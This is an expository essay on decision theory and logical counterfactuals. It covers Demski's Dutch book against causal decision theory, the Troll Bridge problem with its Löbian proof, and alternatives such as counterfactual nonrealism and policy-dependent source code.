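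Suppose a logical trader buys one share in one-boxing for 5 and sells one share in two-boxing for 6. The agent one-boxes and finds $10. By the basic axiom, the share in one-boxing is now worth 10, so the trader has gained 5. But the physical traders know that the big box was full, and they conclude that the agent would have got 11 by taking both boxes. Since they dominate the market, the price of two-boxing moves to about 11. The logical trader sold that share for 6, so it has lost about 5, which cancels its gain. Nobody will ever see what two-boxing would have earned in that round, so the price can stay near 11 forever.

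If the agent two-boxes instead, the value of two-boxing falls from 6 to 1, so the logical trader gains 5 on that bet. He loses 5 on his one-boxing bet, because the physical traders infer that the big box was empty and that taking it alone would have earned nothing.

A trader who holds equal stakes in both options therefore breaks even, while one who bets only that two-boxing is worth 1 loses 5 whenever the agent one-boxes. A trader who buys x shares in one-boxing and sells y shares in two-boxing gains 10(1 − p)(x − y) when the agent one-boxes and loses 10p(x − y) when it two-boxes. Weighted by the probabilities of those choices, p and 1 − p, the gain and loss cancel out for any stakes. To make an expected profit at these prices, the trader would have to predict the agent's choice better than the market does. Demski leaves open whether the logical traders slowly lose their money or break even,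 but either way they do not take over the market.

A commenter on Demski's post asked why the value of the untaken option should depend on what traders believe after the choice. Demski replied that a share in a sentence that nobody will ever settle is worth only what its holder can sell it for the next day. The commenter replied that two traders can disagree indefinitely about such a share, and that the market price could be anywhere between their valuations. If the price did not move, the logical traders would keep their profit on the option taken. Demski thinks it would move, because the physical traders revise their valuation when they see what the agent did. He admits that he has no proof that the physical hypothesis survives, but he also tried to show that it would not and failed.

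The outcome would be different if the market refunded bets on the untaken option, as it does with conditional contracts. After the agent one-boxed, the logical trader would keep the gain of 5 on one-boxing and get his other bet back. After it two-boxed, he would gain 5 on two-boxing and again get the other bet back. The physical traders would lose on every unpredictable round until the logical traders set the prices, and the agent would then one-box. (Demski does not want to use a logical inductor's ordinary conditional prices for this, since they respond to proofs about the agent's action in a way that causes trouble elsewhere.)

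### Eisenstat's defence of the permissive agent

Eisenstat once argued that an agent which never abandons the physical hypothesis is reasonable. The agent one-boxes only as an experiment, since it always thinks that two-boxing pays more on the current round. It can therefore believe that the predictor fills the big box when the agent one-boxes to learn something, but would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. This belief is consistent with everything the agent has seen.

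The defence has some force, because exploration also misled the agent in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor rewards only experiments, the agent cannot learn from them what deliberate one-boxing would bring.

Demski accepts that learning is impossible in Eisenstat's scenario but does not think this justifies a rule that lets the physical hypothesis win in every scenario. An agent that can explain away any number of successful trials this way gains little from making them. We want an agent in the five-and-ten problem to try the ten, see that it pays more, and take it from then on. Demski leaves open whether a rule that favours the logical hypothesis would cause bad behaviour when the predictor does reward experiments, and suspects that the permissive agent may do better in some such cases if it happens to start with the right belief.

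### The Dutch book

Eisenstat eventually gave up permissive CDT because of a different argument. According to Demski, a bookie can make a sure profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, as long as the agent thinks it might take that action.

The repeated Newcomb's problem provides suitable numbers. Let U be the payoff of the current round. The agent accepts the physical hypothesis and thinks it equally likely that it will take one box or two. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 5. Its conditional expectation is 10, because it knows that the predictor is perfect. The bookie trades with it as follows:

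1. Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers a bet for $2. If the agent one-boxes, the bet pays U − 5 dollars (and the agent owes money if this is negative). If the agent two-boxes, the bet pays nothing.
2. The agent works out what the bet is worth from its ordinary probabilities. Given that it one-boxes, U is 10 and the bet pays $5. The probability of one-boxing is a half, so the bet is worth $2.50, and the agent buys it.
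3. At the moment of choice, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $1. The agent now has four options, because it can take one box or two and can keep the bet or sell it.
4. The agent compares these options by its counterfactuals. If it were to one-box, U would be 5 on average, so the bet would be worth nothing and selling it would bring $1. If it were to two-box, the bet would pay nothing, so selling it would again bring $1.
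5. Whether it takes one box or two, the agent sells the bet. It has paid $2 and received $1.

An agent that kept the bet and one-boxed would have collected $5.

The general version has the same structure. Write cdt(a) for the agent's counterfactual expectation of U if it takes action a, and edt(a) for its expectation of U given that it takes a. The bookie offers a bet that takes effect only if the agent does a. The bet pays U − cdt(a) if edt(a) is the higher of the two figures, and cdt(a) − U if it is the lower. In advance, the agent values this bet at

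P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

which is positive whenever the two expectations differ and a has some probability. At the moment of choice, the agent values the bet at zero under every option, so it will sell the bet back at any positive price.

The bookie uses only the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent also knows, and it profits without predicting the agent's choice.

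*Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), an earlier version of Demski's argument, points out that the loss shrinks in proportion to the action's probability. If the agent in the example thought it would one-box only 1% of the time, its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing would be 0.10. The bet would be worth 0.01 × 9.90, or about 10 cents, which is the most the bookie could take from the agent. An agent with limited computing power cannot avoid every small loss, so large disagreements about unlikely actions may be tolerable for a long time.

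### Other ways for causal agents to lose money

In the philosophical literature, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box contains $3. A causal agent must think that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain the money, which makes it worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys that box. But whichever box it buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, so the agent receives $0.75 on average and loses $0.25. In a second scenario, they extend this to a Dutch book with trades at different times.

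*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a Dutch book against CDT. It gives a Dutch book against causal agents who think, when they wake, that tails is twice as likely as heads, and combines it with Christopher Hitchcock's earlier Dutch book against causal agents who think the two are equally likely. According to the paper, CDT is vulnerable because it lets the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. This explanation fits the repeated Newcomb's problem well, since the agent knows that it will never get $11 from a perfect predictor, yet this payoff helps to make two-boxing look better.

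### Does the agent know what it will do?

The most important assumption in Demski's argument is that the agent gives the action a positive probability. A causal theorist can reply that a rational agent knows how it evaluates its options and can work out which one it will take. An agent that is certain it will two-box only has to agree with EDT about the expected payoff of two-boxing, and it does, since both put it at 1. The conditional expectation for one-boxing is undefined, because the agent is certain not to one-box.

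A causal theorist who avoids the Dutch book by insisting that agents know their own actions has to give up what a common version of CDT implies about a problem called Death in Damascus. In this problem, someone must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted the choice and is waiting in the city they will pick. Whichever city they lean towards, the other looks safer, and according to that version of CDT they end up undecided between the two. If survival is worth 10, Death is never wrong, and the odds on each city are even, then the counterfactual expectation for each city is 5 and the conditional expectation is 0. The bookie can then offer the same kind of bet on either city.

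Demski also doubts that realistic agents know their actions in advance. A logical inductor is uncertain of its own prices until it has computed them, so an agent that uses one usually cannot tell exactly which action will rank highest. And CDT is supposed to guide everyone, including people who are unsure what they will do or who sometimes fail to do what they intended.

One commenter objected that the Dutch book fails if the agent's uncertainty comes from forced exploration. Suppose the agent intends to two-box and sell the bet, but a random device occasionally makes it one-box instead. On those occasions the agent has no chance to sell, so it still holds the bet and collects the payoff. It loses $1 when its intended action goes through and wins when the device interferes, which is a gamble rather than a sure loss. Demski replies that the theory still recommends that a one-boxing agent sell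 the bet, and that this recommendation is wrong even if the agent has no chance to follow it. The objection still seems to limit the argument, because the bookie's sure profit requires an agent that is unsure of its action but controls the sale.

Others defended the sale by arguing that when the agent considers one-boxing, it supposes that it will one-box, and this extra information may justify reassessing the bet. Demski replied that the agent observes nothing between the two trades. Even if it did, it would sell the bet no matter what it learned, and an agent that can foresee this should not have bought the bet.

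In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a more radical proposal, held by some philosophers, that people who are deliberating should not treat their own acts as evidence about the past. An agent that followed this advice in Newcomb's problem would give the big box the same probability of being full under both options, so its conditional expectations would agree with the physical hypothesis. But unless it also ignored this evidence when it priced the bet in advance, it would still buy for $2 and sell for $1.

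The bets might also change what the agent does, since the bet in the example pays only if the agent one-boxes, which could give it a reason to one-box. Demski assumes the agent does not expect the purchase to affect its later choice, and suggests dividing all the stakes by 1,000 to make this plausible. That should work unless two actions are almost exactly tied. He acknowledges that this reply is not completely convincing, and that different laws of probability might apply to actions an agent controls, although he does not know what those laws would be.

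### How much does a sure loss prove?

Demski's Dutch book involves trades at two different times, and such arguments are more controversial than those that use only simultaneous bets. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015) counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard, the Dutch books for the probability axioms succeed, but the one for Reflection, the principle that your present beliefs should match the beliefs you expect to have later, fails. So even if the rules of probability are a good model for rules about counterfactuals, a Dutch book with trades at two times may give the rules about counterfactuals weaker support.

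Demski also has an argument that does not involve a bookie. He models the agent's possible futures as a branching tree and assumes that its payoff depends only on the actions it actually takes, not on what it would have done in other branches. When an EDT agent plans ahead, it multiplies the probability of each branch by the value it will assign to its choice there, then adds the results. It therefore has no reason to want its later self to choose differently. A CDT agent does have such a reason before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and would gladly commit itself to one-boxing, though causal theorists do not take this to show that one-boxing is rational.

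Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against judging theories by how much money their followers make. For almost any two theories, one does better on average in some situations, and the paper describes a series of choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Weatherson is responding to the complaint that causal agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Demski's argument is different because the bookie guarantees a loss through trades the agent accepts. Still, the warning makes it harder to treat any one losing scenario as decisive.

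Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, questions the use of traders altogether. Kosoy asks why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent if nobody in the agent's environment can make the trades, and thinks standards for belief should come from standards for successful action. Infra-Bayesianism therefore aims for guarantees about reward. If one of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes part of how its environment works, the agent should eventually get at least as much reward as that hypothesis implies it can.

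Demski accepts that this is a weakness of the approach and would welcome a formal link to more practical standards. He still relies on Dutch books because they have repeatedly led to rules that look attractive for other reasons. The repeated Newcomb's problem also offers a practical reason that does not depend on a bookie. An agent that has tried both actions many times has received 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, and Demski thinks it irrational for it to keep expecting less from one-boxing.

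### Agreement in value

The Dutch book does not show which facts depend on the agent's action. In the XOR Blackmail problem, the agent has received a letter and thinks it is equally likely to pay or refuse. Since the blackmailer writes only when exactly one of payment and disaster will occur, the probability of a disaster is also a half. A causal agent that holds this probability fixed expects to lose 2 by paying (1 to the blackmailer and an average of 1 to the disaster) and 1 by refusing. But its expected loss conditional on paying is 1, and conditional on refusing it is 2. The bookie can exploit this difference, even though the causal agent is right that paying does not prevent the disaster.

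In XOR Blackmail, an agent that changed its counterfactuals to match its conditional expectations would pay the blackmailer. Demski responds that XOR Blackmail, like counterfactual mugging, is a problem about when an agent should ignore what it has learned, and he does not expect a theory of counterfactuals to solve it. Separating this problem from the theory of counterfactuals is coherent, but it means that an agent can obey the rule and still give in to blackmail.

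The rule is also less strict than a formula. Demski conjectures that the two expectations will converge if the agent cares enough about the future and does not fear traps. While they differ about an action, such an agent has a good reason to try it, because learning which is right may improve many later choices. An agent that is short-sighted or afraid of the action may never try it, and its expectations may then differ forever. Demski calls such a belief "potentially rational but never defensible".

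Even where the rule applies, it requires only that the counterfactual and conditional expectations be equal, not that the agent calculate one from the other. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent could learn from experience that one-boxing would bring 10 and store this as a counterfactual, without ever dividing one probability by another. The bookie could not take its money, because its conditional expectation is also 10. But since the agent has not defined one expectation as the other, the two can still differ in a situation it only imagines, such as one where it has proved that an action leads to disaster.

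## Should a proof about an action settle what the action would bring?

An agent can escape Demski's bookie by making its counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones. The obvious way is to follow evidential decision theory (EDT) and use conditional expectations for every decision. But conditional expectations must agree with what the agent has proved, so once it has proved that an action brings disaster, it must expect disaster given that action. In a problem called Troll Bridge, such an agent refuses a valuable action that would have been safe, however confident it was beforehand of the action's safety.

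### The bridge and the troll

*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. A safe crossing is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll destroys the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10. In the first version the bad reason is faulty mathematics, so the troll acts only if Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent:

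```
def U():
    if A() == "stay": return 0
    return -10 if PA is inconsistent, otherwise 10
```

The agent looks for proofs about what each action brings, starting with the highest payoff:

```
def A():
    for u in (10, 0, -10):
        for a in ("cross", "stay"):
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u": return a
```

Starting from the top does the work of the chicken rule, so spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind do not trip this agent up. But let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

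1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10 or that crossing brings 0. So PA has proved one of these.
3. PA has now proved that crossing brings two different payoffs, so it also proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", since the antecedent is false. PA can verify that this proof exists, and the agent's code makes it cross if there is such a proof. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
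5. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not. It is inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

PA also proves that staying brings 0. If it is consistent, it proves nothing better about crossing, so the agent stays. (The post itself supposes the crossing first and applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. In the order used here, step 6 no longer depends on supposing that the agent crosses.)

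Step 2 reasons backwards, from the crossing to what the agent's proof search must have found, and the next three steps derive from this that arithmetic is inconsistent. This is backward enforcement, as in Eisenstat's counterexample on proof length. One commenter observed that the inference is sound for a bystander. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent wants to know what crossing would cause, which is a different question.

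The post calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Like the lesion, a hidden fault would both produce the action and cause the harm, and the agent avoids the action because it would be a sign of the fault. Surgery on the action would not change whether PA is consistent. Another commenter suggested building the direction into the logic by adding a causal relation stricter than implication and having the agent accept only proofs that its action causes the payoff. That would block step 2, but someone would still have to specify which facts cause which.

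The agent's refusal is defensible in this version. It acts only on proofs, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that crossing is safe. But its certainty about what would have happened if it had crossed is strange, as in Eisenstat's counterexample.

Some readers thought even this was sane. One explained that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that exposing the queen leads to checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move, reasoning that only weak players expose their queens and a weak player would bungle the checkmate.

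After a long exchange, Demski conceded part of the point. If a player has an independent reason to think a move is foolish, making that move can be a sign of more bad play to come. The reasoning goes wrong when the move looks foolish only because of the bad play expected after it. He also allowed that the proof-based agent might be reasoning in the first, sensible way, since it never takes a risk it has not proved safe.

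### An agent that can weigh risks

The second version removes that excuse. This agent has probabilities that respect logic, so it gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It decides by three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

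The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent gives probability 0 only to what its logic refutes, the rule applies only when its logic has proved that it will not cross. It then crosses, so its logic has proved a falsehood. The troll is again punishing faulty logic. With P as before, the argument is shorter:

1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves P, and that the agent crosses.
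2. The agent crossed either because crossing had the higher expected utility or because its probability of crossing was 0.
3. Crossing cannot have had the higher expected utility, because the proof of P puts it at −10 and staying brings 0.
4. So the agent's probability of crossing was 0. The troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

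Steps 2 and 3 are again inferences from the crossing to the fault that must have produced it. The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it stays.

Given the proof of P, the agent assigns probability 0 to crossing safely, so any probability it still gives to crossing belongs to cases where its logic has failed. Its expectation given crossing is therefore −10, whether it was 50% or 99.999% sure of its logic beforehand. Yet it seems that an agent 99% sure of its logic ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. The agent would still refuse if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, even though crossing would then be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of a fault in its logic below about 99.99999%.

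In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski counts a refusal to cross as a real Troll Bridge problem only if the agent refuses regardless of its prior, even though it could cross safely. An agent that stayed away because it thought PA was probably inconsistent would merely be cautious.

Small changes to the agent make little difference to the argument. If the agent breaks ties by crossing, the troll can treat a tie as another poor reason to cross and destroy the bridge, and the same argument applies. A commenter asked about agents with limited computing power, which might cross because they have not found the proof. If "has a proof" means "has a proof that this agent can find", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answered that the bounded version, which Critch proved, can take its place under some further assumptions.

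### Learning to cross, and then stopping

Occasional exploratory crossings do not show the agent that the bridge holds. Exploration, like the chicken rule, makes the agent cross for some reason other than that crossing looks good, so the matching troll destroys the bridge when the agent explores. An agent that has proved P for some round would cross on that round only by exploring or through a fault in its logic. The bridge falls in both cases, so P again follows by Löb's theorem.

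Demski reports, without giving the proof, that the same happens to logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) with exploration. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. A market that prices every proved sentence at $1 corrects the rich trader's false price in the priced five-and-ten problem, but here the same rule overrides a long record of safe crossings.

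A learner that does no logical reasoning has a milder problem. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner with a pessimistic prior may never find out that crossing is good, while one with an optimistic prior crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. A harsher troll could punish every crossing not supported by a record of earlier safe crossings. Then no learner could build up such a record, and there would be nothing wrong with staying away. In neither case does a learner refuse to cross regardless of its prior when it could obviously do better.

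Demski does not claim that a good agent must respect logic in this sense. A learner might handle Troll Bridge well because it eventually discards any hypothesis that performs badly there. But he thinks we would learn little from its success about the right way to reason. A capable learner presumably does something like logical reasoning internally, and we would still want to know how that reasoning avoids the problem the proof creates.

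Nor can the agents described here simply drop the chicken rule, because the much more common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem would return.

### Respecting logic a little less

Both proofs rely on the agent acting on a proof that crossing is bad if it has one. In an ordinary logical inductor it does, because traders can profit by buying a proved sentence priced below $1, and they can keep buying until the price rises. If the market limits how many bets each trader can make, the price may stay too low to change the agent's decision. In that case the agent would cross even if it saw a proof of P, so P no longer follows from the agent's having a proof of it, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

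Demski finds this interesting but unprincipled. A trader who buys a proved sentence for 97 cents gains 3 cents for certain. The looseness is a small but pure loss, and by every principle for judging the agent's beliefs, we should remove it. But if we do, the agent makes a much worse decision at the bridge. Demski paraphrases the advice to such an agent as "hang loose in this one case, would you?" He would want an independent reason for the exception, and in the meantime looks for a solution in which the agent updates fully on every proof.

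A commenter proposed that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the dangerous proof, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding it. But the proof is short and an agent's early beliefs are usually poor, so an agent that stopped in time would not know much about anything. Returning to earlier beliefs can fail if a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only when the agent has realised that she is doing so. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action earns the reward, but she still punishes it for taking any other.

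### Equal in fact, different under a supposition

Eisenstat first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory (CDT), in the broad sense that includes logical counterfactuals. Permissive CDT passes easily because its counterfactuals don't have to follow its agent's proofs. The agent may prove that crossing leads to −10 and still hold that crossing would bring 10. But a bookie can exploit that freedom. Demski therefore wants something between permissive CDT and what he calls the inferential theory, the idea behind EDT that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. Almost any version of the inferential theory fails Troll Bridge, since "I cross" and "if I cross, I get −10" together imply "I get −10".

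His proposal is that the two kinds of expectation should match in the real world but need not match inside a hypothesis. Consider an agent that, for whatever reason, has these expectations (treating the actual risk of an inconsistency in PA as negligible):

| | Expected from crossing, conditional | Expected from crossing, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's real situation | 10 | 10 |
| Supposing that PA proves crossing brings −10 | −10 | 10 |

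Suppose again that PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses. In the original argument, this implied that PA was inconsistent, because if PA were consistent, an agent with such a proof would have stayed. This agent decides by its counterfactuals, so it may have crossed because it expected 10 from crossing. The supposition therefore does not show that PA is inconsistent, and if PA is consistent, the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. So P no longer follows from the supposition that PA proves P, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

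Since the argument fails, the agent never finds a proof of P, and its conditional expectation can stay at 10. The situation in the second row of the table never arises, so the bookie has nothing to exploit.

The supposed situation is still odd, because the agent could deduce that it will stay while its counterfactuals recommend crossing. By Demski's basic axiom, a counterfactual about an action must come true if the agent takes the action. This is modus ponens for counterfactuals, which most theorists accept for logically simple cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*. In the second row, the agent accepts both that crossing would bring 10 and that it gets −10 if it crosses, and by the axiom both can be true only if it does not cross. For the argument to fail, the agent has to follow its counterfactuals and cross.

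A commenter found this alarming because an agent that keeps a counterfactual after proving the opposite appears to be ignoring conclusive evidence, and might do the same where the proof correctly predicts what the action would bring. Demski replied that he accepts exactly this drawback, and that any solution has to, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will fail at the bridge. In his view, a counterfactual matches reality if its prediction comes true whenever the agent takes the action. An agent can learn such a counterfactual by crossing many similar bridges. He also cites the five-and-ten problem as evidence that implication is an unreliable way to predict what an action would bring.

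### Two unfinished routes to restrictive CDT

So far the agent's two expectations agree by luck, and a theory has to explain why they would agree. Demski calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory, or restrictive CDT. Its rules should guarantee that the counterfactuals an agent eventually learns approach its conditional probabilities, at least where it gets good feedback, but must not force the two to be equal at every moment. In particular, the rules cannot turn a proof of "if B, then A" into the counterfactual "if B were true, A would be true", because a proof that crossing is bad could then stop the agent from crossing.

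One option is to add axioms to permissive CDT, under which an agent in the repeated Newcomb's problem can keep believing that two-boxing would have paid $11. The axioms would have to be strong enough for the logical hypothesis to win in that problem, but weak enough to leave the agent free to cross the bridge.

These demands are hard to meet together, because most natural axioms bring in some logic. We might want the agent to hold that exactly one of "crossing would bring 10" and "crossing would not bring 10" is true. But if we add many such rules, the agent may be unable to suppose an action it knows it will not take, because the supposition would contradict what it knows. An agent built this way also has less freedom than the permissive agent to believe what it likes about untaken actions. Demski had no set of axioms to propose in 2021.

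The other route is to refund bets on the untaken option. But a logical inductor's ordinary conditional prices come from the ratio formula, which divides one price by another. Suppose "the agent crosses" costs $0.50 and "the agent crosses and gets 10" costs $0.45. The conditional price of a safe crossing is 0.45 / 0.50, or $0.90. If someone proves P, the second share becomes worthless and the conditional price falls to 0, even if no one has ever seen a bridge fall.

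Demski would replace this ratio with a primitive conditional bet, a contract with its own price. A buyer might pay $0.90 and receive $1 if the agent crosses safely or nothing if the bridge falls. If the agent stays, the buyer gets the $0.90 back. Traders could learn that a proof of "if B, then A" usually makes A a very good bet given B. If they kept seeing safe crossings, they could also learn to make an exception for the proof about the bridge.

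This means rejecting the ratio formula more thoroughly than philosophers usually do. Some decline to define conditional probability as a ratio, partly because the ratio is undefined when the condition has probability zero. But as far as Demski has seen, they still accept the formula whenever the condition has positive probability. With his contracts, the formula would fail even then, at least under a supposition.

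The formula also protects traders' prices from a simple attack. Suppose a proof of P has pushed the price of "the agent crosses and gets 10" to zero while the primitive contract still costs $0.90. A trader could sell the contract and take the share for free. He returns the $0.90 and loses nothing if the agent stays, and he keeps the $0.90 if the agent crosses, because the share covers anything he owes on the contract.

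If the market allowed this trade, traders would push the contract's price down until it matched the ratio, and the agent would again refuse to cross. So it seems the market would have to restrict the trade, which looks a lot like the looseness Demski wanted to avoid. He half accepts the comparison, and writes that one could see his proposals as "sort of" giving more principled reasons to be loose.

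Primitive bets probably still need the chicken rule, because an agent learns nothing from a refundable bet on an action that has no chance of happening. Demski does not think this defeats the proposal. If the agent crosses, the cause could be either the chicken rule or a high price for the contract on crossing. The second is a good reason to cross, so the argument cannot establish that the troll acts. Demski believed that somebody had once worked out something like these bets for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it. He suspected that the earlier version had responded to proofs anyway.

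### A troll that punishes the mismatch

The agent crosses because its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ in the supposed situation. The troll could destroy the bridge because of that difference. Demski answers that such a troll would punish anyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT does not cross either, it would be obvious that nobody should cross, and the dilemma would disappear.

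A commenter on *Troll Bridge* raised the objection in two forms. In the first, the troll punishes an agent whose counterfactuals do not match reality. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses because it expects 10. We can conclude that the troll acts only if we know that this expectation is false, meaning that the bridge really falls. But we have only supposed that PA proves this, which does not make it true. If the bridge stands, the expectation was correct and the troll has no reason to act. The commenter accepted that this form of the argument fails.

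In the second form, the troll punishes any crossing based on a counterfactual that contradicts a proof. This time the argument works. If PA proves P and the agent crosses because it expects something better than −10, its expectation contradicts the proof, so the troll destroys the bridge and P is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P. Demski accepts the conclusion and says he would resign himself to never crossing such bridges. The troll's rule makes implication the correct guide to action, so an agent that doesn't cross has understood the situation.

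Defenders of proof-based decision theory object to the original troll in much the same way. They hold that the agent's action does control whether PA is consistent in this problem, so the agent's reasoning is sound and the troll is unfair. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for an agent to think it controls the consistency of arithmetic.

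The two complaints are not equally strong, though. If arithmetic is consistent, the original troll lets an agent cross safely when it crosses because of its counterfactuals, so an agent that decided differently would have earned 10. Under the second modified troll, an agent that compares its options can cross safely only if it believes staying is worth −10 or less. The commenter who noticed this loophole thought a troll could fairly treat such a silly belief as another bad reason to cross.

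## Can an agent do without logical counterfactuals?

The proposals above all try to work out what would follow if a fixed program returned something it does not return. Some researchers think an agent never needs to answer that question, because it can compare its options by using its uncertainty about what it will do, or by supposing that it was a different program all along. Traditional causal decision theorists also reject the question, because they think only the physical effects of an act matter.

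### Only the agent's uncertainty

Jessica Taylor described two alternatives to logical counterfactuals in 2020. Taylor objects to logical counterfactuals because, if program "A" returns X, a world in which "A" returns Y contains a contradiction that anyone who reasons about that world for long enough will find.

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While the agent deliberates, it does not know what it will do, so it can use the ordinary "if" of logic to work out what must follow from each action, then choose the action with the highest guaranteed utility. Once it has worked out that it takes X, sentences beginning "if I take Y" are trivially true for any other action Y, but by then the agent no longer needs them to choose.

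A nonrealist agent considers only possibilities that it cannot yet exclude, so it never has to imagine an impossible world. But an observer with more computing power may already know that the agent takes X, and so cannot use the same sentences to judge whether Y would have been better. This relativism, which Taylor recognised as a problem, makes it hard to say that an agent made a mistake by taking the five-dollar bill. Nonrealism also leaves the problem of spurious proofs unsolved, since an agent may become sure of its action too early. A nonrealist agent therefore probably needs the chicken rule, and Taylor accepted that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

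Demski objected that ordinary "if" sentences work badly when an agent plans for something it has not yet seen. Suppose a light has an even chance of being green, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to press a button or not if it sees green. The sentence "If the light is green, I press" is true in the half of cases where the light is not green, and in the quarter where the light is green and the agent presses. If the agent supposes this sentence is true, the probability of green falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as though planning to press could change the light.

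Taylor replied that the agent should already have observed the light when it considers pressing. That avoids the problem, but an agent that always takes account of what it has observed refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski would replace the "if" sentences with conditional probabilities that do not obey the ratio formula, but this depends on the unfinished work on primitive conditional bets.

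### A different program

At the time, Taylor preferred the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot reads its own code, finds that it is program "A", and takes action X. Taylor argues that if it had taken Y, it would have been running some other program, say "B". It would then have read "B" instead, so that world contains no contradiction.

This blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The proof uses the agent's code to show that the agent does not take the ten. An agent that supposes it takes the ten no longer assumes that it has that code, so it can still evaluate the option. Taylor concluded that such an agent does not need the chicken rule.

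However, the supposition also implies a different physical past. If the robot had read "B", its programmers would have written "B", and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepted that these differences must eventually trace back to something like different random events or initial conditions. An agent that reasons this way seems likely to choose the wrong bet on the initial conditions of the universe, because it would expect those conditions to change with its choice.

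It is also unclear which program "B" is. A commenter suggested a copy of "A" with an exception for the present situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to develop the idea. But we also have to say where the exception came from. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, somebody could have added it before the copying, which changes both twins, or afterwards, which changes only one. Both stories are consistent, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

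Demski's main objection was that worlds containing the other program might be very strange. Suppose going left has always yielded 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a program that goes right despite this experience, and the most likely world with such a program might be one where going right yields 100.

Demski imagined a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs are in worlds with unusually high rewards, the agent should find an attractive one by about N = 10. It then goes right whenever it has done so on only a tenth of its turns, because it might be that program, and so never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that this argument was loose.

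Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals require supposing something even stranger, that a perfect optimiser prefers the worse path. It is easier to suppose that the agent is not a perfect optimiser. But she also saw a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, because the choice becomes evidence about the process that produced the agent. She later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought. She has since worked on decisions using linear logic, in which reasoning from a premise uses it up.

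Another reader was content to let designers choose the alternative world. To suppose that a broken vase is whole, for example, we first delete the fact that it broke and anything that implies that it broke. There may be several ways to do this, with different results, and the reader thought the designer was free to choose among them. That seems reasonable if the designer knows which problems the agent will face, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of predictor has to choose the deletions itself.

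### Learning which universe contains you

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of learning for agents that are uncertain about their own programs. In their framework, called MUPI, an agent has probabilities for different universes. Each universe specifies both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. The agent updates these probabilities when it observes something and also when it acts. If it takes action a after history h, the probability w of a universe λ becomes

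w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes a in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is the average of this probability over all universes. To evaluate an action, the agent makes the same update in advance and calculates the expected reward.

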